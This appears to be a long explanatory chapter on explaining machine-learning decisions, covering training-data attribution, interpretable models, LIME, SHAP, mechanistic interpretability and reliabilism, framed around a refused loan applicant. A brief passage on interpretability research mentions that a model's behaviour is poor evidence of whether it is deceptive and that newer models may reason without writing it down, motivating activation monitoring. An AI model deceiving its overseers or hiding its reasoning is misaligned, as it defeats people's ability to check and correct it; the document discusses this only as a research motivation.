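In the second step, if a phrase has three words that each make up a hundredth of all text, its word frequencies multiply to one in a million. For a phrase of two words that each make up a ten-thousandth, the product is one in a hundred million, so the shorter phrase takes priority. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest phrases, but the documents they found that way were less relevant.

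To make the first step fast, Ai2 sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, like entries in a dictionary. The tool can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it has to search, rather than reading through all the text, which would be far too slow. For 4.6 trillion positions, 43 halvings are enough. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

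In one example, an OLMo model generated the claim that the Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in at least ten training documents. The user can open a document, read the context and often follow a link to the original web page to judge whether it is reliable. In another example, the model solved a competition math problem, and OLMoTrace found one line of its calculation in the training data.

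Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the answer, or as evidence that it is true. Hanna Hajishirzi, who leads Ai2's language research, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", though she added that a link made intuitive sense. The model might have learned the fact from many other documents that word it differently, which OLMoTrace would not find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in searches for copied program code, where exact matching fails once someone renames the variables. OLMoTrace also requires access to the full training data, which many developers keep secret.

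### Tests with known answers

Tests of attribution in language models have long given discouraging results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. But such tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows which of billions of documents a model learned a particular fact from.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues solved this problem by using invented facts. They further trained a language model with about 4 billion parameters on documents about fictitious functions, each of which always returns the same value. They then asked the model about a function, in a format that none of the documents used, and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents from which it had learned the answer. They measured recall,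 the share of the right documents that a method finds. If 50 documents contain a fact and 20 of them are among the method's top 50, its recall is 0.4.

TRAK, a standard method that compresses gradients to save computation, had a recall of about 0.9 with one document per fact and below 0.1 with 50 documents per fact. EK-FAC's recall fell less, from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues also added distractors, documents that copied the format of the question but were about an irrelevant function. These reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero.

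Much of the trouble came from how the methods score a document. They average over all its tokens, although only a few contain the fact. Suppose one token in a 200-token document scores 100 and the others score 0. The average is 0.5, so an irrelevant document in which every token scores 1 will rank higher. The usual loss also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned a fact well enough to give the answer a probability of 99%, this factor is 0.01, and the most informative token in the document barely affects the score.

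Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of the settings with distractors, the two changes raised the recall of a simple gradient method from 0.01 to 1.00. Across six methods, the average gains ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also helped TRAK on an existing benchmark of real facts. When the researchers removed the documents it ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy on the facts dropped by 40%, compared with 8% under the old scoring, so the documents ranked highest with the new loss mattered more. But the invented facts all had one-token answers, and the right number of tokens to average varied between tasks, which makes it hard to choose outside a test, where there are no known answers to check against.

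Repetition also causes a problem that better scoring cannot solve. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one of them will probably not change the model's answer. By this test, no single document is responsible for the answer, although the 50 together are.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a large collection of text, then trained them again without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned the things a fact connects, such as Paris and France. They focused on questions that a model got right only when trained with those sentences, because the sentences had evidently made a difference there. They then tested whether three influence methods could pick out the removed sentences.

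On average they could, since the removed sentences mostly scored higher than the rest. The highest-ranked examples were more mixed. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples had the relevant pattern, compared with at most 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", and at most 35% for facts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top examples for a fact mentioned both things it connects, while 66% mentioned just one.

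Some of the other examples were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee", which may well help a model learn when to write "himself". Others look more like accidents of the scoring. The fragment "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly for a fact about Buenos Aires, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to an adjustment that gives a name more weight when the sentence is very short. Facts were also hard to remove. Taking out the relevant sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so it must have got most of its right answers from something else. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained each only once, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

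Two methods may trace the same answer to different training examples. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods from four families, which use gradients, a model's internal states, separate models that represent the meaning of a text, or shared words. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family and rarely exceeded 65% between families, compared with 50% for guessing. They warn that somebody acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

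### Why simple word matching can do better

BM25 is the standard formula for word matching, and OLMoTrace also uses it to rank documents. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) explains that BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Although it ignores the model, it did well throughout Yu and colleagues' tests, while most of the gradient methods failed. The name of an invented function is extremely rare, and it appears both in the question and in every document that gives the answer. BM25 puts nearly all its weight on that name, while the gradient methods dilute it by averaging. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, BM25 found the reflexive pronouns perfectly, probably because the pattern depends on particular words such as "himself". It did worse than the best influence method on two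 of the other three patterns and on facts.

Word matching fails when wording is a poor guide to meaning. *FASTTRACK* (2024) gives the example of a query stating that a company's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month. BM25's second result shares most of its words with the query but does not support it, because it puts the figure at over 95 million. BM25 also found fewer of the right documents and more of the wrong ones when the text was paraphrased.

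Influence methods also have this problem. Grosse and colleagues found that a training example's influence drops to nearly zero if its key phrases appear in the opposite order from those in the query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that tracing a single answer favours examples with similar wording, even when the investigator is interested in a broader trait such as flattery. They instead trace a pattern in the model's internal activity that represents the trait. When they removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model, the trait became weaker. Their method requires access to the model's internals and some prior idea of what to look for.

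Many of these comparisons also reward methods for finding documents that *state* a fact. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) argues that attribution should find causes, not shared words. By that standard, BM25's good results are weak evidence of which documents shaped the model. But a user checking whether an answer is true may find a document that states the fact more useful than one that caused the model to repeat it.

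### What users can conclude and what developers want

What a lay user can learn from a traced example depends on the method that found it. If the lender uses a nearest-neighbour model and shows the applicant every loan used to compute her score, she sees the score's actual basis. She can object that one of those borrowers had a much less secure job, or that one of her own missed payments was the bank's error. If the lender uses another type of model, similar loans show her how comparable borrowers fared, but not how the model arrived at 60%. An influential loan is useful to someone with access to the records, who can check whether its label is wrong. A text match proves that the words were in the training data and gives the user a source to read.

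None of these examples shows that the decision was right. The applicant may be more like the two neighbours who repaid than the three who defaulted. Experiments with users are needed to find out whether seeing examples helps people tell good decisions from bad ones.

Developers may be the people most interested in tracing. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed six people who built machine-learning systems and four who used them, in fields such as healthcare and recruitment. None had heard of training-data attribution. The users generally had little interest in the training data, or no time to look into it. They were more concerned about when to trust the system and whether they were using it correctly. The developers spent much of their time on the data and saw attribution as a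 way to find the cause of an error.

Nguyen and colleagues then surveyed 31 developers, who had to work out why an imaginary bird-identification app and an imaginary credit-scoring app had each made a mistake. They could choose to see one to ten relevant training examples. In 64% of cases they chose ten, and nobody ever chose one. They said that seeing several examples gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their own theory about it. Since ten was the maximum, some might have wanted more.

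The developers could also define "relevant". In 38% of cases they asked which examples would matter most if removed, in 23% if relabelled, and in 39% if given more weight in training. The last option stood in for collecting more data of the same kind. Most attribution research has focused on the effect of removing a single example, which no participant asked about.

All three methods can rank only examples that are in the dataset, so they cannot trace the applicant's score to loans that the lender never made. But her strongest objection may be that the lender has made hardly any loans to people like her, or that it refused the people who would have shown that such borrowers repay.

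## The case for explaining the model

Training examples and repayment records concern people the lender has already dealt with. A new applicant may differ from all of them, and her score then depends on the calculation the model performs. People who want lenders and hospitals to explain their models argue that anyone who knows the calculation can predict what the model will do with a new case.

Suppose that, among the 20,000 past loans, the borrowers who missed two or more payments were the same ones who had debts above half their income. One model might raise the risk score for missed payments and another for debts. The two models would score each past borrower identically, so neither a dataset explanation nor a test on old loans could distinguish them. If a new applicant has large debts but has never missed a payment, the first model rates her as safe and the second as risky. A person who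 had read both models would have expected this. A tester could also have discovered it with an invented application, but only by thinking of that combination first.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work, makes the same point about AI in general. Two models can behave identically in tests even though one relies on sound features and the other on fragile shortcuts. Tests can also confirm that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

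Advocates of explaining the model disagree about how to do it. Some would use only models that people can read. Others keep complex models and calculate an explanation for each decision, or try to work out what the parts of a neural network compute.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

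Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

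The neural networks had learned from the same kind of records, so the researchers assumed they had picked up the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they only had to change one weight to correct it.

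The flaw came from the data, and the researchers found it by reading a model. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed it, because the asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care and mostly survived, as the model predicted. An explanation of the dataset might have mentioned that the patients' outcomes reflected their treatment, but readers would have had to guess which patients this affected.

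Caruana's group later fitted a more flexible readable model, a generalised additive model, to the records of 14,199 of these patients. Like the lender's weighted sum, it adds up a contribution from each input, but the contribution can follow a curve. For age, the risk is flat up to 50, climbs steeply between 66 and 90, and then levels off. The model also had ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as being at lower risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete or redraw any curve without changing the others.

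Whether the asthma curve needs correcting depends on how the model will be used. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose patients' treatment. A reader therefore has to know some medicine and the model's purpose.

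### A model short enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. The lender's model could be a short table of points, like the ones doctors have long used to assess patients (these points are invented):

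| Question | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| Are the applicant's debts more than half of a year's income? | 2 |
| Has the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year? | 1 |
| Is the applicant's income below $35,000? | 1 |
| Has the applicant been in the same job for five years? | −1 |

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 35% | 60% |

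The refused applicant earns $30,000, has large debts, missed two payments and recently changed jobs, so she gets 4 points and a risk of 60%. If one of the missed payments was the bank's error, her risk should be 35%. If she instead reduces her debts to below half her income, it will fall to 17%. She and the loan officer can also see what the table leaves out, such as that her new job is more secure than her old one.

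A computer can choose the questions and points in the table. The algorithm looks for the combination that minimizes the sum of the prediction error and a penalty for length. In a version that produces lists of rules, a penalty of 0.01 per rule means the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best combination is computationally hard, but Rudin reports that newer algorithms can do it in minutes for datasets with a moderate number of inputs.

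Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire also makes errors likely. If staff enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

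Cynthia Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which whoever deploys the black box would have to prove that no such model exists. A milder proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are for the same task.

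A model can be readable and still be wrong. A self-employed applicant can work out her score from the table in seconds, but she cannot tell from it that the lender has hardly any evidence about people like her.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Many researchers assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) include a chart of this trade-off in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, though they advise developers to choose interpretable models wherever performance allows. They imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and explains nothing, and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time and can explain every decision. They write that most people would hesitate to trust the tool. But relying on the doctor would mean 130 more wrong diagnoses among 1,000 patients. That is a lot of extra errors to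 accept for an explanation, unless there is reason to doubt that the tool's 2% error rate will hold for new patients.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns such as income and debt. In 2018, FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. She suggests this happens because limited data usually allows many different models to fit almost equally well, and a set that large probably includes a simple one. This gives people a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't prove that one exists.

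She also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models and correcting the errors they noticed in the data.

The results from Caruana and colleagues partly support her. This table gives the AUC of four models on the pneumonia data and on a larger dataset, where the task was to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days:

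| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model matched or beat the opaque ones on both tasks, while logistic regression fell clearly behind on readmissions. But the additive model for readmissions has 4,456 terms. A doctor can look at the six terms that matter most for one patient, as in the paper, but nobody will study all 4,456 before the hospital starts using the model. The disagreement about accuracy is therefore partly over how short a model has to be to count as readable.

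Rudin accepts that neural networks perform much better on photographs and speech, but she would still build them to be as interpretable as possible. One such network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photo, such as the head or throat, with parts of training photos. It is about as accurate as the network it was adapted from. No interpretable model yet performs as well as a large language model.

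### Explaining one decision at a time

A lender that keeps its neural network can use feature attribution to divide a score among the applicant's details. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method called LIME. It has four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photo.
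2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a short weighted sum that reproduces the model's outputs on those copies as closely as possible, and show its largest weights.

LIME needs only black-box access, because it explains a model by testing it many times around a single case.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad model to test whether such explanations would help people recognise one. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies with 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

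They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the model misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it distinguished the animals. The students then saw the same photos with the patches LIME picked out, and answered again.

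| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

As in the pneumonia project, the fault came from the data, and people noticed it by examining the model. But the experiment had no comparison group that only looked at the photos a second time, and 12 students had already thought of snow. Snow is also easy to recognise as irrelevant, which may not be true of a fault in a credit model.

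The same paper gives an example of misleading test accuracy. A model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in message headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts with this word were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second model, trained without many of the misleading words, did worse on the posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Non-experts who saw explanations from both models were good at choosing the second. Still, the researchers could be sure this was the right choice only because they had tested both models on the web pages.

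### Dividing the score fairly

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) criticised LIME for relying on rules of thumb, for instance about how much weight to give each altered copy of the input. It proposed SHAP, a method that uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

Suppose the lender's model gives an average applicant a risk of 10%. High debt alone raises it to 30%, low income alone raises it to 20%, and the two together raise it to 60%. The applicant has both, so there are 50 points to divide. The effect of each factor depends on which one we add first:

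| Order | Added by debt | Added by income |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 20 (from 10% to 30%) | 30 (from 30% to 60%) |
| Income first | 40 (from 20% to 60%) | 10 (from 10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The Shapley values are the averages, 30 points for debt and 20 for income. With more inputs, the average covers every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

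φᵢ is the share of input i, M is the number of inputs, S is a group of the other inputs, and |S| is its size. The sum runs over every possible S, including the empty group. f(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, this proportion is always one half. Thirty inputs form more than a billion groups, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

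Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing the score into one number per input has all three of the following properties. The shares add up to the difference between the score and the base. An absent input gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

Calculating the output for "high debt alone" involves choosing which incomes to use, because the lender's model cannot run without one. SHAP averages the model's output over the incomes of other people. In principle, these people should have similar debts, but programs often draw incomes from everybody, as if debt and income were unrelated. This can change the share assigned to each factor.

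The shares also conceal how the two factors work together. Compare three lenders:

| Lender | Neither factor | Debt only | Low income only | Both | Share of debt | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| B | 10% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 30 | 20 |

All three lenders would tell the applicant that debt added 30 points to her score and income added 20. If she cleared her debts, her score would fall to 20% with lender A, 30% with lender B and 40% with lender C. From the explanation, she might expect 30% from all of them. If each lender refuses applicants above 25%, clearing her debts would get her a loan only from lender A.

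At lender A, debt alone adds 20 points and income alone adds 10, but together they add 50, so 20 points come from the combination. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that Shapley values split this extra amount equally between the inputs involved, so the reader cannot tell that the inputs interacted. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) recommends adding scores for interactions, which here would be +20 for lender A, 0 for B and −20 for C. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that a negative score still does not show whether two inputs can substitute for each other or whether one cancels the other's effect. A model with ten inputs also has 45 pairs to score, so the explanation soon becomes long.

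Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem affects SHAP and similar methods when they are applied to any type of model about as flexible as an ordinary neural network. Someone who knows only the shares cannot be sure of predicting the effect of changing an input any better than by guessing. A positive share does not mean that increasing the input would increase the score, and an input with a share of zero can still affect the score. In a weighted sum, for instance, SHAP calculates the share for income by multiplying its weight by the difference between the applicant's income and the average. An applicant with an average income therefore gets a share of zero, even though a pay rise would lower her score.

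The theorem shows only what can happen with some model of that type, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They advise users to decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model repeatedly with changed inputs. To tell the applicant what would happen if she cleared her debts, the lender can enter her application again without them.

### Whether the explanation matches the model

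Rudin's more basic objection to explanations calculated afterwards is that such an explanation is a second model that approximates the first. If it matched the original perfectly, the lender could use it instead. If it agrees with the original for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the original's decisions for the other 10%, and an applicant does not know which group she is in.

An explanatory model and the model it approximates could agree on every decision while using different information. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in this data, so a formula that uses race can imitate a tool that does not. An explanation of an image model's decision may also leave out almost everything of interest. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat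 maps for a photo of a husky, one marking the evidence that it is a husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that only the complete model could match its own behavior in every case, but they reply that an explanation of one decision has to be accurate only for similar cases. LIME can measure how far its weighted sum departs from the model in those cases and report this to the user. They also tested LIME on models they already understood, which classified book and DVD reviews using at most ten words from each review. LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is encouraging, but these models were simple enough to read directly, unlike the models people need LIME to explain.

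An imperfect explanation can still help a researcher find a fault in a model. Once LIME has highlighted the snow, the researcher can test the model on more photographs of huskies in snow. If it classifies them as wolves, the fault is real, no matter how accurate LIME was. A sensible-looking explanation is much weaker evidence that a model is sound, because the approximation may have missed a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues go too far when they write that an explanation "enhances trust" in a network that misclassified an acoustic guitar as an electric one, on the grounds that the network had relied on the fretboard. An approximate explanation can also mislead a refused applicant, who may spend a year correcting something that was not the reason for the refusal.

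### Looking inside neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. A neural network consists of many units, called neurons, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Researchers can record the activations while the network runs. They can also change the activations and see whether the output changes, which is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation.

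In networks that recognise images, researchers found neurons that respond to wheels and others that respond to cars, and wheels in the lower part of the picture help activate the car neurons. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that language models were more difficult because most of their neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. His colleagues concluded that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons, which they called superposition.

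For example, two neurons could represent three concepts. Activations of 1 and 0 could represent concept A, 0 and 1 concept B, and 0.7 and 0.7 concept C. The first neuron responds to both A and C, so it has no single meaning, but each pair of activations represents one concept.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to recover such combinations. It learns a list of them from many recorded activations. It has to reconstruct each recording from entries in the list, with a penalty on the total strength of the entries it uses, so that only a few are active at a time. If both neurons are at 0.7, this could be C at a strength of about 1, or A and B at 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4. The autoencoder will use C because the total is smaller. This will usually be right if concepts rarely occur together, but it will be wrong if the text involved both A and B.

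The result is a long list of "features", which here means internal concepts, not inputs such as income. Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for music genres that express discontent. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Researchers can also strengthen a feature. When Anthropic strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

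Circuit tracing follows how features activate one another and produces a diagram of the steps behind a single output. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" leads it to answer Austin. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the start-up Goodfire, have since replicated and extended the work. In their joint account, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the work to biology because nobody designed the mechanisms they study.

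Amodei's main argument for this research is that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He adds that companies cannot use opaque models where the law requires an explanation, as in mortgage assessments. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" that would reveal a wide range of problems, and was willing to bet that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

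Rudin's objection also applies to these tools, because they rely partly on approximations. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the method, traces the steps in a "replacement model", in which more readable components replace parts of the original. The diagram describes the original only to the extent that both models compute the output in the same way. Researchers can check this by changing a feature in the original and seeing whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. But Barez and colleagues warn that many features from sparse autoencoders may play no causal role, and that a circuit may be only one of several that produce the same behaviour. Most methods also explain only one word of output at a time, and a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds.

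The leading research groups have meanwhile changed their aims. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models and would work directly on practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team used to focus mainly on completely understanding how networks work, but now prefers research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what matters. The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly and investigate why models have misbehaved.

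Some researchers remain more hopeful about understanding models in detail. In 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in a blog post that networks may be easier to read than people had thought. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review, he re-examined a neuron in an old image network that seemed to respond to both cars and cats, and found that it responded to a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. If that is roughly right, tracing one circuit can explain a particular answer, but it cannot rule out a fault elsewhere in the model. Much of this work also assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, which Barez and colleagues say is still largely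 untested.

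## The case for judging a system by its results

People can check whether a system makes good decisions without understanding how it makes them. At an event in Sydney in June 2017, Google's Peter Norvig questioned how much explanations add to such checks, partly because humans are not very good at explaining themselves either. According to TechCentral.ie's *Google's research chief questions value of explainable AI* (2017), he said psychologists had found that people decide first and then produce an explanation when asked, which may not be the true one. Machine learning might work the same way, with one system trained to give an answer and another trained to explain it.

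Norvig imagined applying for a loan and being told that he didn't have enough collateral. He couldn't tell from this explanation whether that was the real reason or whether the lender didn't like his skin colour. But somebody who looked at the lender's decisions across many different cases might notice a bias.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from white people and 1,000 from black people, all with about the same collateral. It refuses 200 of the white applicants and 350 of the black applicants, and sends all 550 the same letter giving collateral as the reason. Any one of the letters could be true, but collateral cannot explain the 150 extra refusals, because both groups had about the same amount. The cause could be skin colour or something else that differs between the groups, such as income. A tester can narrow it down by changing the input slightly and seeing whether the output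 changes, as Norvig also suggested in Sydney.

The totals are less useful to individual applicants. Even if prejudice caused all 150 extra refusals, nobody could tell from the totals which of the 350 black applicants would otherwise have got a loan. A refused applicant also can't see the decisions on other applications, so she depends on the lender, a regulator or a journalist to compare them.

Norvig saw value in explanations, saying in Sydney that it was "good to have the explanation" as well as other checks. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Peter Norvig*, he preferred to talk about trust, validation and verification, and described explanations as one tool for achieving them. He also wanted applicants to be able to converse with the system and ask what would have happened if their circumstances had been different. To answer such a question correctly, the lender has to run the model on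 an altered application, so this kind of explanation is a form of output testing.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Philosophers who defend judging systems by their results often point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors used both drugs because patients got better.

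Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, an operation that takes out much more than the tumour, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed cancer and died more often than those who did not take the supplements.

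An engineer's explanation of why a bridge will hold is good evidence because engineers know nearly all the physics involved. Nobody understands disease or loan defaults that well, so a careful test of the results is usually better evidence than a convincing explanation. Regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, and they could likewise restrict a machine-learning system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. The comparison is imperfect because a drug is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs depend on local equipment and record-keeping, and its developer can change it with an update.

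A system's good record is grounds for trusting it only in the uses that the record covers. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, gives the example of epicycles, the small circles that astronomers once added to the planets' supposed orbits around the Earth. The theory was wrong, but for centuries it predicted the planets' movements very accurately. A navigator could safely have used it to find Mars in the night sky, but a flight to Mars planned with it would have missed the planet.

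*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a paper of the same name by the philosopher Maya Krishnan. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" is too vague to be a requirement, and that people want it mainly as a means to other goals, such as fairness. She thinks they should pursue those goals directly, with whatever methods work. She also distinguishes the causes of an output from a justification for it. When we ask people why they gave an answer, we don't want to hear which of their neurons fired, and a description of the path through a neural network may be just as unhelpful.

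Judging a system by its results works well for goals that people can measure separately. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender treats two groups equally can compare how often it refuses each one. It works less well for an applicant who wants to correct a mistake in her file, because she needs to know which details counted against her. "Reliable" is as vague as "interpretable" until somebody specifies what the system is reliable at, and for whom. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

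### The argument from reliability

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020) argues that people in general already take this view of machine learning without realising it.

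Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, which have far too many steps for a person to check. They called their version computational reliabilism and expected much of it to extend to other uses of computers. For the applicant with a score of 60%, the argument would go like this:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. The lender's model is a reliable way of estimating risk.
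3. The loan officer believes that the applicant's risk is 60% because of the model.
4. The officer's belief is therefore justified, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

Taken literally, the first premise means that the officer's belief would be justified even if nobody had ever tested the model, provided that it happened to be reliable. Traditional reliabilists accept this. Durán and Formanek do not, and require anyone who considers a method reliable to have reasons for thinking so. Those reasons may need further support, and the two philosophers admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. They list four sources of evidence, which suit a learned model to varying degrees:

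| Source | For a simulation | For the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements | There are no equations from a theory of default to check, but the lender can compare scores with repayments |
| Robustness | See whether simulations built in different ways agree | See whether models built in different ways agree |
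| Track record | Look at how well the same techniques have worked before | The same |
| Expert knowledge | Ask experts about the assumptions and the range of plausible results | Ask credit experts, who may not be able to tell what the model assumes |

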